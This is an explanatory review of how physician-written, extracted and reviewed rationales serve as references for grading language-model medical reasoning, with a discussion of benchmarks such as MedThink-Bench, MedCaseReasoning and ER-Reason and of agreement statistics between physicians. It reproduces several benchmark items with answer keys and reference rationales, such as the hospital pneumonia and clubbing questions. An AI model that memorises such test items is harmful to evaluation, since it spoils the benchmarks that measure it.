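# Physician-written rationales as the standard for grading language-model reasoning in medicine

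## What is a physician-written rationale, and why grade a model against one?

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Researchers have mostly tested the medical ability of these models with exam questions. The best-known set, MedQA, has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers several possible answers, and a key gives the correct one. Answer-only scoring grades a model only on whether its final answer matches the key. A computer can do this cheaply, and most headlines about a model "passing" a medical exam are based on this kind of scoring.

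A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring them. Some benchmarks grade a model's reasons as well as its answers. For each answer, physicians write, or at least approve, a rationale, which is a short justification explaining which findings in the case matter, what they imply, and why the other options fail. A rationale used as the standard for grading a model is a reference rationale. Graders compare it with the model's reasoning trace, the text the model produces on its way to the answer. Older models write a trace when prompted to work through the problem in steps, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Many newer models do so unprompted, though some providers hide the trace or release only a summary.

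Doctors can then compare the two texts, but this is slow. Many projects give most of the work to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output with or without a reference rationale.

### A case of pneumonia, scored two ways

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe one such benchmark, MedThink-Bench, in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It has 500 questions that take several steps to answer, each with a rationale in separate steps. Two physicians annotated every question, and a third settled disagreements. In one question, a 62-year-old man who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke develops a temperature of 38.4°C and starts to cough up pus. He has crackles at the base of his right lung, and an X-ray shows new consolidation on that side, meaning that fluid or pus has filled the air spaces. The model has to choose the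 most likely microorganism from five options, and the answer key gives *Staphylococcus aureus*.

The physicians' rationale runs as follows:

1. The blood count and the fever suggest a bacterial infection.
2. New fever, a purulent cough and consolidation a week after admission raise the suspicion of hospital-acquired pneumonia, a lung infection that patients catch on the ward.
3. When that infection comes early in the stay and the patient is not on a ventilator, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause.

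Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, answered *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a bacterium better known for pneumonia caught outside hospital. Its trace gets much of the way to the right answer. It identifies pneumonia from the fever, cough and X-ray, and a bacterial cause from the blood count. From the hospital setting, it infers that the organism should be one of those common in hospital-acquired pneumonia. It then adds that *Streptococcus pneumoniae* can also cause hospital-acquired pneumonia, and gives it as the answer.

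Answer-only scoring compares two letters. The model wrote B, the key has E, and the score is 0. The step score comes from a different comparison. The judge receives the question, the whole of the model's rationale and one physician-written step, and returns yes or no on whether the rationale supports that step. The same check then runs for each remaining step, and the score is a simple fraction:

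$$R = \frac{\text{physician steps that the model's text supports}}{\text{all physician steps}}$$

Here R is 2/3, because the trace contains the bacterial infection and the hospital-acquired pneumonia but lacks the step about *Staphylococcus*. Zhou and colleagues average each kind of score over all the questions, giving each model an accuracy and a separate reasoning score.

The general name for R is reasoning recall, the share of steps in the reference rationale that a grader finds in the model's text. It shows a developer where the argument broke off, which a score of 0 alone does not. But recall doesn't measure the rest of what the model wrote. Llama's trace calls a white-cell count of 8,900 slightly elevated, although most laboratories would report it as normal, and this error does not lower its recall. The physicians' first step relies on the same count, so the reference is also open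 to question. Catching such errors requires reasoning precision, the share of the model's own steps that are correct or supported.

### Four combinations of answer and reasoning

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or unsound. Reasoning is sound here if the findings it states are correct and the conclusion follows from them. A rationale can therefore state only true facts and still be unsound. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* has a separate error category for this, "reasoning error despite factual accuracy".

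| Answer | Reasoning | Answer-only score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 1 | *Staphylococcus aureus*, by way of the physicians' three steps |
| Right | Unsound | 1 | Lung cancer, after dismissing another disease on a false ground |
| Wrong | Largely sound | 0 | *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, after correctly identifying hospital-acquired pneumonia |
| Wrong | Unsound | 0 | Tuberculosis, on the ground that the patient has a cough |

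Answer-only scoring gives every right answer a 1 and every wrong answer a 0, regardless of the reasoning behind it. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes how a model can get the same mark by reasoning through the case, recognising the answer among the options, or remembering the question from its training data.

Wrong answers attract attention, so good reasoning behind one has some chance of being noticed. In the niacin case from *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, an analysis of the model DeepSeek R1, the physician who reviewed the reasoning found a sound diagnostic path that ended in the wrong choice of treatment. A faulty explanation for a correct answer is harder to find. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) points out that such a fault goes unreported unless somebody also evaluates the explanations for correct answers.

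*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) checks language models' reasoning against physicians' published comments on the individual answer options in the Spanish exam for specialist training. In one question, a former smoker with chronic lung disease develops clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, and the correct answer is lung cancer. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, chose that answer, but it ruled out pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that fibrosis is not usually associated with clubbing. Fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing, but the physician had rejected it because it would not bring the clubbing on so suddenly.

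Across four open models from 2025, 13% to 38% of correct answers dismissed at least one wrong option for a reason that an LLM judge marked as unsound. These rates are probably too high, because the judge misread some reasons where the question had a negatively worded option, and no physician checked its grading. But the clubbing example doesn't depend on the judge's grading, and any answer key would give it full marks.

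### The case for grading the reasons

One reason to grade a model's reasoning is that physicians must be able to defend a diagnosis. In *VeriDx*, Cao and Chen (2026) write that every suspected disease creates obligations to check the key evidence, rule out alternatives, resolve contradictions, consider useful tests and justify stopping. Naming the right disease does not meet any of these obligations. Reasons also matter when a doctor and a model disagree, a point that *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, makes in favour of having models explain themselves. A doctor who sees only the answer "*Streptococcus pneumoniae*" can only accept or reject it, but one who also sees the trace can find the doubtful claim, that this bacterium is the most likely one to catch on a ward, and compare it with the hospital's own laboratory records.

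Exam scores also have little room left to rise. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) measured 96.86% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on MedQA, meaning it missed 40 of 1,273 questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal put human experts at 87% on the same test. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical examination, too close together for the exam to rank them.

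This argument has limits. The best model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested still trails experts on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with a score of 83.8% against their 90%. And scores near the maximum are a reason to write harder questions, which need not involve rationales. The highest answer accuracy on MedThink-Bench itself was only 69.2%.

Harder questions seem less able to address the worry that a model was right by luck. If a model picked the right option on bad grounds, we have little reason to expect it to be right about a patient whose case differs in some detail. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. The clinical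 content had not changed, but all six models scored 9 to 38 percentage points lower. Llama-3.3-70B, the model in the pneumonia case, fell from 81% to 43%.

Sixty-eight questions is a small sample, later models have replaced all six, and the two models built for extended reasoning lost the least. Still, more recent models show a related weakness. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options, mean accuracy over twelve models dropped from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop is probably an artefact, since a question written for a list of options can have several defensible answers without it. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) cites earlier findings that models sometimes choose correctly with key parts of the question missing. Both results show that a correct choice can depend on the wording and layout of an exam, though neither comes from examining rationales.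 Grading the reasoning is one way to look for that dependence directly.

### The case for outcomes

The opposing view is that a model should be graded on whether its answer helps the patient. Earning two-thirds of the credit for a rationale doesn't help a man with pneumonia if the recommended antibiotic doesn't cover *Staphylococcus*. Medicine has long accepted drugs because trials showed that they worked, sometimes decades before anyone understood how, so it is fair to ask why software should face a stricter test.

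Answers are also far easier to check than rationales. Matching a letter to a key takes no judgement and almost no time, whereas expert grading of the rationales in MedThink-Bench took Zhou and colleagues an average of 3,708 minutes, or about 62 hours. Asking for reasons can also change how well a model answers. When Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues had several models give a reason for every option, Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell from 77% to 62% on the same questions.

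Two further points favour grading answers. First, *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes AlphaMed, whose developers used simple rules to reward its answers to multiple-choice clinical questions and gave it no worked reasoning to imitate. The model still developed medically meaningful reasoning, so the correctness of an answer evidently carries some information about the reasoning behind it. Second, some systems offer nothing else to grade. The "decision models" that Freyer and colleagues tested return a choice and a set of probabilities, with no text. These models reached at most 89.08% on MedQA, at low cost and typically in well under a second. Freyer and colleagues see possible uses for them in triage and in checking treatments against a patient's recorded contraindications.

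The weakness of this view is that exam answers don't measure patient outcomes. Like a rationale, an answer key is an expert's judgment, only shorter. The survey by Ren and colleagues found a pronounced gap between exam performance and accuracy on tasks drawn from real hospital data. Records of what happened to patients would be better evidence than either an answer key or a rationale. Where a hospital can collect them quickly, as when a laboratory culture identifies a bacterium within days, the case for grading rationales is weak. It is much stronger where results come late or the condition is too rare for anyone to count successes, because the reasons are then among the few things a doctor can examine before acting.

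### What a match might show

When a model's trace supports all three of the physicians' steps, people draw at least three conclusions from the score, and each needs its own evidence.

One is medical correctness, meaning that what the trace states is true and supports the answer. A match shows this only if the physicians' steps are correct. A mismatch does not show that the trace is wrong, because a model may reason correctly by a route that the physicians did not write down.

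Another is likeness to physicians' reasoning, which is the closest to what the score measures. But the score compares the model with only a few physicians, and only with what they wrote for an annotation project. Ren and colleagues describe clinical reasoning as a cycle in which a doctor forms hypotheses, works out what each would predict and gathers evidence until one stands out. A three-step rationale, written by someone who already knows the answer, leaves out most of that cycle.

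The boldest conclusion is about how the model reached its answer. A rationale's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects the process that produced the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility with the example of a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student scores well but fails once the answer depends on a subtle finding in a heart tracing. If the same student wrote a justification afterwards with a textbook open, it could match the physicians' rationale step for step even though the answer came from the memorised rule. An examiner who saw only what the student wrote could not tell. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that readers should not take a model's reasoning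 trace as a faithful account of its internal decision process, and that a trace can create a false sense of transparency.

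## How are physician rationales collected?

Physicians wrote the three steps in the pneumonia case for a grader to use. This is the most direct way to obtain a reference rationale, but it is slow, so many projects instead reuse reasoning that doctors wrote for another purpose or have doctors check a model's draft. The results all tend to be called expert rationales, although the experts did quite different work on them.

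A *written* rationale is composed by a physician. An *extracted* rationale comes from a physician's text, but someone or something else, usually a model, has selected the reasons and reworded them. A *reviewed* rationale starts as a model's text, which a physician corrects or leaves unchanged.

A rationale also depends on what the physician knew when writing it. A physician who writes after the biopsy result has come back knows which findings mattered and may leave out suspicions that proved wrong. The reference rationale can then include reasons that nobody could have given from the facts in the question.

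### Written for grading

For MedThink-Bench, Zhou and colleagues gathered questions from ten public datasets. Several, such as MedQA and MedMCQA, are collections of exam questions, while PubMedQA has questions about research papers. They removed duplicates and any question that needed an image. Ten medical experts then chose the final 500 and sorted them into ten domains, from pathology to public health and ethics.

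The two physicians assigned to each question worked independently, with the third as referee. In an overview of the project, Zhou and colleagues instead describe experts working together until they reached consensus. The difference matters because an outsider can compare rationales written separately, but a group that talks until it agrees leaves no record of where its members differed. Either way, only one chain of reasoning remains for each question, and the grader never sees the alternative.

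The questions came with their answer keys, so the physicians only had to explain a known answer. They were writing for a grader, which is why the steps are short and separate. This format doesn't require them to say what other answers they considered. The pneumonia rationale, for example, has no step that rules out *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, which was Llama's answer.

Zhou and colleagues report no model drafts at this stage, and they present this as an advantage over datasets whose reference rationales come from a model and may contain its mistakes. Writing new rationales also helps because the questions were public, so models may have been trained on them. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this for about 25% of the questions with MedGemma-27B and 12% with Llama-3.3-70B. On 200 questions without such signs, both models' answer accuracy was noticeably lower, but their reasoning scores hardly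 changed. This would be expected if the models had memorised some answers but had not been trained on the rationales. The benefit may not last, because the rationales are now online too.

### Extracted from published case reports

A case report is an article in which clinicians describe a patient, typically because the disease was rare or hard to recognise. Many include a passage on the diagnoses that the doctors considered and why they dropped them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, turned this literature into a benchmark, with models doing nearly all of the work:

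1. They collected 98,994 open-access case reports from January 2005 to April 2025.
2. They kept the 28,313 that contain the word "differential", as in differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings.
3. OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote each report as a teaching case, with a presentation that stops before the diagnosis becomes obvious, a numbered list of diagnostic reasons, and the final diagnosis.
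4. The same model scored each report for quality. Wu and colleagues dropped reports with major gaps in the presentation, fewer than two plausible alternatives or no stated diagnosis, which left 19,428.
5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each teaching case with its source article. Any flag removed the case, and 14,489 remained.

The 897 test cases come from the reports that scored highest for transparent reasoning and for the need to combine several findings.

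The list of reasons is partly in the clinicians' own words. Wu and colleagues told o4-mini to include every alternative diagnosis in the article, each with a short summary of why the doctors considered or rejected it and a supporting quotation. The model writes the summaries and decides where one reason ends and the next begins. That decision affects reasoning recall, which counts reasons. If the model splits one argument into three items, a trace that misses the argument is counted as missing three reasons instead of one.

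Physicians came in only at the end, since Wu and colleagues judged expert checking of every step too expensive. Four board-certified physicians reviewed 100 randomly selected cases:

- In 98% they found no invented details.
- In 92% they judged the diagnosis faithful to the article and reasonably inferable from the presentation.
- In 93% they judged the reasoning steps faithful to the report and clinically relevant.

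These are good figures for an automatic process, but the physicians reviewed fewer than 1% of the cases. If the 7% error rate holds across the whole collection, around 1,000 cases have faulty rationales. The physicians also mainly checked whether each step matched the report, so a step could pass even if the report's doctors had reasoned badly.

Wu and colleagues describe the dataset's reasoning as clinician-authored, but Zhou and colleagues list the dataset among those that rely on model-generated rationales. Both descriptions are partly right, so "extracted" should be its own category. Zhou and colleagues also list MedR-Bench there. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs* (2025) introduces that benchmark, which also builds on published case reports and has 1,453 structured patient cases annotated with reasoning.

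### Hindsight in case reports

Clinicians write a case report after the case is over, for colleagues who may see the same disease. A benchmark asks a model to solve the case from the beginning. These purposes can conflict badly, as in an example that Wu and colleagues print in full.

A 47-year-old woman has a mass in her left breast, which doctors found by screening. A needle biopsy shows ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, and she chooses to have the breast removed. The presentation stops there. The reference diagnosis is sebaceous carcinoma, a rare cancer whose cells resemble those of the skin's oil glands, and the reference rationale has two items:

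1. The tumour is not invasive ductal carcinoma, because sebaceous carcinoma forms lobules or nests of cells with sebaceous features.
2. It is not glycogen-rich clear cell carcinoma, because that cancer typically reacts to a stain for glycogen, which sebaceous carcinoma cells do not produce.

Both reasons depend on what a pathologist sees under the microscope, but the presentation mentions neither sebaceous features nor a glycogen stain. A model that reasoned well from the facts given would probably diagnose a ductal cancer, which would be wrong. It could give neither reason unless it listed rare tumours and described how a pathologist might tell them apart.

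The instructions for Gemini's check covered this fault, requiring every reason to refer only to information in the presentation and the diagnosis to be reasonably deducible from it. The case passed anyway. We can't tell from one example how common the problem is, though the physicians' 92% suggests that most diagnoses can be reached from the presentation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some unsolvable cases remain.

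Even when the reasons are based on the patient's presentation, a case report is selective. The physicians who write it know the final diagnosis and have a few paragraphs to explain why it was not a more familiar disease. They need not record every inference they made on the ward. To account for this, Wu and colleagues measure reasoning recall but not precision.

### Exam explanations put to a new use

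Medical exam candidates study explanations of past or practice questions, and some benchmarks reuse these explanations as reference rationales. MedBullets pairs difficult exam-style questions with explanations, and MedExQA provides more than one explanation per question. CasiMedicos collects doctors' comments on the Spanish exam for specialist training. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues took the lung cancer question about clubbing from the same exam.

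An explanation written for an exam candidate serves a different purpose from a rationale written for a grader. A candidate who picked a wrong option wants to know why it was wrong, so a good explanation covers the alternatives as well as the answer. In the clubbing question, if the rationale had argued only for lung cancer without addressing pulmonary fibrosis, a grader could have missed the model's false reason for ruling out fibrosis.

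Someone writing an exam explanation usually knows the answer, as someone writing a case report does, but hindsight does less harm here because an exam question has to include enough information for a candidate to reach the answer. The breast cancer case would be an unfair exam question by that standard.

Having several explanations of the same answer also gives a grader more chances to recognise a sound argument. The main drawback is that if an explanation has been online for years, a model may have been trained on it, and a close match might reflect memory. MedThink-Bench draws questions from ten sources, including MedBullets and MedExQA, but Zhou and colleagues had physicians write new rationales for them.

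### Short reasons attached to single judgments

Emergency doctors have to act before they know how a case will end, so their reasoning is a useful contrast to case reports. *ER-REASON* (Mehandru, Zack and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 3,984 emergency visits to a large academic hospital. Emergency notes often give reasons for decisions, but doctors under time pressure leave a lot out, so the first version of the benchmark, from May 2025, added 72 rationales that residents and attending physicians were paid to write. They used an application with a fixed sequence of questions: which diagnoses to rule out, which findings and tests would narrow the list, and what treatment to plan.

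In a data release of the same name, Molina, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) explain that the doctors listed possible diagnoses from the patient's main complaint, some demographic details and a one-line summary, without seeing the final diagnosis. The resulting text is very different from a case report. For a man who had fainted, one physician listed several possible causes without choosing between them. These included dehydration, a narrowed heart valve, an abnormal heart rhythm and a simple faint, perhaps from a tug on his urinary catheter. The physician also considered a blood clot in the lung, because the man had cancer, which makes clots more likely, and a drug reaction, but only if he was having chemotherapy. An earlier scan had shown a little fluid around the heart, which the physician thought might be pressing on it.

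Of all the texts described here, this one comes closest to a doctor reasoning forward from incomplete information. It is hard to grade, though, because another competent physician might have left out the heart valve problem and added a seizure, and there is no final answer to compare the two lists against.

The May 2026 version adds a more tightly structured task, a script concordance test, in which physicians judge how much a new finding should raise or lower belief in a diagnosis. Two board-certified emergency physicians prepared 194 cases from randomly sampled visits. Each case has a one-line summary and up to five candidate diagnoses, each paired with a piece of evidence. The physician sees one piece of evidence at a time, scores it from −2 (makes the diagnosis much less likely) to +2 (makes it much more likely), and then ranks the candidates again. Two attending physicians worked through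 every case independently, and a third settled disagreements. Only 78 of the cases have all five steps, so there are 787 judgments in total, each with a one-sentence reason.

A one-sentence rationale says much less than the paragraph about the man who fainted, but it explains one score for one diagnosis given one finding. A grader can therefore tell at which step a model went wrong. But the 2026 cases also reintroduce hindsight. According to Molina and colleagues, they draw on the final diagnosis as well as the complaint and the emergency doctor's notes. A physician who knows that the patient had a clot in the lung may give a fast pulse a higher score than a colleague on duty would have.

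Mehandru and colleagues had models work through the cases with and without the short reasons, which gives some idea of how much the reasons contain. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in its thinking mode, identified the final diagnosis in 70% of cases without the reasons, 86% with the physician's reason for the current step, and 88% with the reasons for all earlier steps as well. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, improved from 50% to 77%. The physicians may have supplied clinical knowledge that the models lacked. But they already knew the diagnosis, and their reasons may have leaned towards it, partly giving the models the answer. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeating the experiment with reasons from physicians who had not seen the outcome.

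### An ideal answer broken into criteria

A rubric lists separate criteria that a response either meets or misses. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports that HealthBench's developers worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. HealthBench has 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 different criteria, roughly ten per conversation. The physicians wrote criteria specific to each conversation, covering accuracy, completeness, communication and how well the response follows instructions.

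Ismail and colleagues' own dataset is much smaller, with five scenarios, but it shows more clearly how reasoning can become a rubric. A practising clinician invents a difficult case from their specialty and drafts an ideal answer. The answer is then split into non-overlapping criteria that each test one thing. Every criterion has a justification, a guideline where one applies, and a weight from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician reviews the rubric for medical soundness, sensible weights and omissions. The five rubrics contain 184 criteria, of which 108 have the top weight.

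Splitting an argument into parts can lose the connections between them. In one scenario, a patient is taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a diuretic and the blood-pressure drug losartan. Together these damage the kidneys, which then clear salicylate (the active substance in aspirin) more slowly, and the patient's salicylate poisoning gets worse. A rubric that only required "kidney injury" and "salicylate poisoning" would give credit to a response that mentioned both without connecting them. Ismail and colleagues avoid this by requiring the response to name the drug combination as the cause of the kidney injury and to explain how the injury adds to the poisoning.

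A rubric is still not quite a rationale, since Ismail and colleagues tagged only 123 of the 184 criteria as reasoning, and others concern safety, format or style. They also knew the answer because they had made up the patient. Unlike someone writing a case report, they could choose the facts in the scenario and make sure that the ideal answer followed from them.

Models helped select the scenarios and grade the responses, but they did not supply the ideal answers. Ismail and colleagues kept a scenario only if three leading models averaged below 0.60 on it, so the models' low scores partly result from this selection. Models also graded the responses alongside the clinicians. When the grades from at least two of the three models differed from a clinician's on a criterion, the clinician reviewed the grade and made the final decision.

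### Expert review and expert writing

A rationale described as "expert" may not have been written by a physician. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares eight datasets for medical reasoning, including its own, and seven of them supply reference rationales. The paper marks three of the seven, MedThink-Bench, MedCaseReasoning and ASCENT, as expert-reviewed. For a fourth, experts examined only a sample, and the paper records no expert review for the other three.

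The amount of work physicians did varies widely across the seven datasets. MedThink-Bench is the only one in which physicians wrote all the rationales. In MedCaseReasoning, they checked 100 of 14,489 cases, and ASCENT combines physician writing with physician checking.

| Dataset | Who worded the reference | Original reader | Did the author know the answer? | What models did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
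| MedThink-Bench | Physicians | Grader | Yes, from the key | No drafting reported |
| MedCaseReasoning | o4-mini, quoting clinicians | Other clinicians | Yes | Selected, extracted and checked |
| Exam explanations | Doctors and exam teachers | Exam candidates | Usually | Need not be involved |
| ER-Reason, 2025 | Emergency physicians | Grader | Not when listing diagnoses | No drafting reported |
| ER-Reason, 2026 | Emergency physicians | Grader | Cases drew on the final diagnosis | No drafting reported |
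| Ismail and colleagues | Clinicians' ideal answers, split into criteria | Grader | Yes, they invented the case | Helped to select cases and prompt rechecks |
| ASCENT | Physicians and DeepSeek-R1 | Grader and model in training | They had the whole question | Drafted |

ASCENT takes 1,238 MedQA questions and divides each into the stages of a consultation, such as the patient's history, the physical examination and the laboratory results. Each stage after the opening complaint includes the new findings, the diagnoses they suggest and why. Four board-certified physicians annotated 680 of the questions. They could consult drafts from a small Llama model, but 97.7% of the final texts differ substantially from the draft.

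For the other 558 questions, DeepSeek-R1 drafted the rationales based on chains of reasoning from another model's training data. A board-certified physician and a medical student reviewed and corrected the drafts, and the physician checked all of the student's changes. They left 57.1% of the drafts unedited, so the rationales for about 319 questions, roughly a quarter of the dataset, were written entirely by a model and approved by a physician.

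Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepSeek-R1's greater ability and note that the same two reviewers checked every draft. This is plausible, since DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than the Llama model that produced the other drafts. But the edit rate doesn't show whether a draft was right or merely read well. The four physicians also had to produce an annotation, whereas the reviewers of DeepSeek-R1's drafts started from one that already looked finished, and it is easier to accept a reasonable sentence than to consider what one would have written instead.

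Some of the reasons in ASCENT do not really reflect anyone's reasoning. When a new finding was not decisive enough to change the suspected diagnosis, Choi and colleagues used a stock sentence to say that the earlier impression still stood.

A reference drafted by a model may also favour that model. Choi and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on the finished benchmark, grading the diagnoses it suspected at each stage. Its F1 score, which rewards finding the reference diagnoses and penalises wrong extras, was 0.65, while the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.53. Some of that gap could be because DeepSeek-R1 had also drafted many of the reference diagnoses. But drafting can't be the only factor affecting scores, because OpenAI's o3-mini had no part in it and scored 0.72.

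## How far do physicians agree with one another?

In both MedThink-Bench and ER-Reason's script concordance test, a third physician settled disagreements between two others. How often this happened matters when interpreting a model's score, because missing a step that almost any doctor would have written is a worse fault than missing one that half would have left out.

### How to measure agreement

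Raw agreement, the share of judgments on which two graders match, can be high by chance. Suppose two physicians grade responses against a rubric, agree on 90% of the criteria, and each mark 90% of the criteria as met. If they had assigned those marks at random, both would have marked "met" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of criteria and "not met" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total agreement of 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

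$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These physicians agreed 90% of the time, compared with the 82% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.44.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), two physicians scored the diagnostic tests that OpenAI's o1-preview proposed for published cases. They gave the same score in 113 of 130 cases (87%), but kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.26 because nearly all the plans earned the top mark.

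Plain kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad. On a graded scale, a weighted kappa penalises small differences less. Mehandru and colleagues use one for ER-Reason's scale from −2 to +2, with a penalty of

$$w_{ij} = \frac{|i-j|}{4}$$

for scores *i* and *j*. A +2 against a +1 costs a quarter as much as a +2 against a −2.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses, as opposed to differences between graders. There are several versions, and some describe one grader while others describe the average of a panel. An average is steadier, so the same physicians get a higher figure when a study reports the panel version. If $R_k$ is the ICC for the average of *k* graders, the figure for a single grader is

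$$R_1 = \frac{R_k}{k-(k-1)R_k}$$

*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) between 0.748 and 0.940 for a panel of five experts and calls their scoring highly reliable. That description is fair for the panel's average scores, but a single expert's scores are less reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a single-expert ICC of about 0.37 for advice on how to take a medicine, the lowest result, and 0.76 for the Western diagnosis, the highest.

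### Agreement on model answers and clinical cases

The two emergency physicians in ER-Reason gave a new finding exactly the same score 52.6% of the time. They agreed better on the final ranking of diagnoses, with a Spearman correlation of 0.766, where 1 means identical rankings. So physicians can differ on how much each finding counts and still rank the diagnoses similarly.

Exact agreement was similar in Brodeur and colleagues' emergency experiment. Two physicians graded lists of possible diagnoses for 76 patients at three stages of their care, without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written each list. They gave the same score, on a scale from 0 to 5, to 496 of 911 lists (54%), and kappa was 0.51.

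An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), also reports that the same two physicians had a kappa of 0.66 when grading 143 published case conferences and 0.42 when grading six diagnostic vignettes. Each kappa therefore describes particular graders doing a particular task, and none of these figures is a general rate of agreement among doctors.

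In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether a response met one criterion. Most combinations of response and criterion had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. They agreed on the other 77.5%, but chance alone would produce about 65% agreement because they marked 77% of criteria as met. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at roughly 0.36.

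Borgohain and Mariathas report that OpenAI's own paper on HealthBench puts agreement between physicians lower, at 55% to 75%. The difference probably comes from the measure used, since those figures nearly match physicians' macro-F1 scores against one another, which range from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, uses macro-F1 for this reason.

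In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked 20 clinicians to rate 56 model-written texts for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Some texts were consultation notes and others were answers to medical questions. Agreement between clinicians had an ICC of 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.295 to 0.585). This ICC is for the average of two raters, and the formula above gives around 0.27 for a single clinician. *MedHELM* had already adjusted the ratings for how strict or lenient each clinician was, so differences in strictness can't explain the low figure. The small number of shared texts may explain part of it, because the analysis included pairs of clinicians who had rated as few as two texts in common.

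Some studies have found much higher agreement. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a weighted kappa of 0.88 between two assessors who rated models' reasoning about four blistering diseases of the mouth. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), physicians scored models' reasoning on rare diseases with a seven-part rubric, and the ICC over 5,600 scores was 0.802. Both tasks were narrower than HealthBench's, and the *CLExEval* graders used a rubric that its developers had refined through trial annotation. The ICC also tends to rise when responses differ widely in quality, and one of the two models in *CLExEval* was clearly better than the other.

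Most of these figures come from physicians marking someone else's text or choosing a score. Writing a rationale leaves more room to differ, and none of the figures measures how often two physicians working separately would write the same one.

### What changed between IDEA and Revised-IDEA

Medical schools graded written reasoning long before language models existed. IDEA is a 15-item tool for assessing the notes that medical students write when they admit a patient. It covers the case summary, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the reasoning, and the alternatives. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) report intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) for IDEA of 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. They consider this good enough for feedback to students but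 not for high-stakes decisions. Revised-IDEA, a 10-point version for notes by doctors in training, had an ICC of 0.84 (confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90).

The most likely explanation for the improvement is clearer instructions. In *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, Schaye, Miller and colleagues identify the original tool's lack of descriptive anchors as a threat to its reliability. An anchor describes what a response must contain to earn a given score. Without one, two graders can see the same strengths and gaps in an explanation and still score it differently because they have different ideas of "good". The physicians who revised the tool also worked through real admission notes together, which probably helped them agree on how to interpret it.

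The comparison isn't controlled. IDEA's figures are for three separate scores on students' notes, while the revised figure is a single one for notes by more experienced writers. Some of the gain could come from those differences.

A clear scale can also stop being informative when nearly every response is good. Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians apply Revised-IDEA to 80 responses by o1-preview. The physicians agreed on 79, with a kappa of 0.89, but 78 responses ended up with full marks. The kappa therefore depends on very few responses and provides little evidence of whether the two physicians would agree on weaker reasoning.

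### Why physicians disagree

One cause of disagreement is error, as when a physician overlooks a laboratory value, misreads a criterion or gets tired. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which introduces the MedEvalArena benchmark, gives some idea of the size of the problem. Physicians working alone answered 73.3% of 30 questions correctly. When two physicians answered each question and an adjudicator settled any split, 91.7% of 60 answers were correct. Both sets were small and their questions were different, so the true benefit of adding a second physician and an adjudicator could be much smaller.

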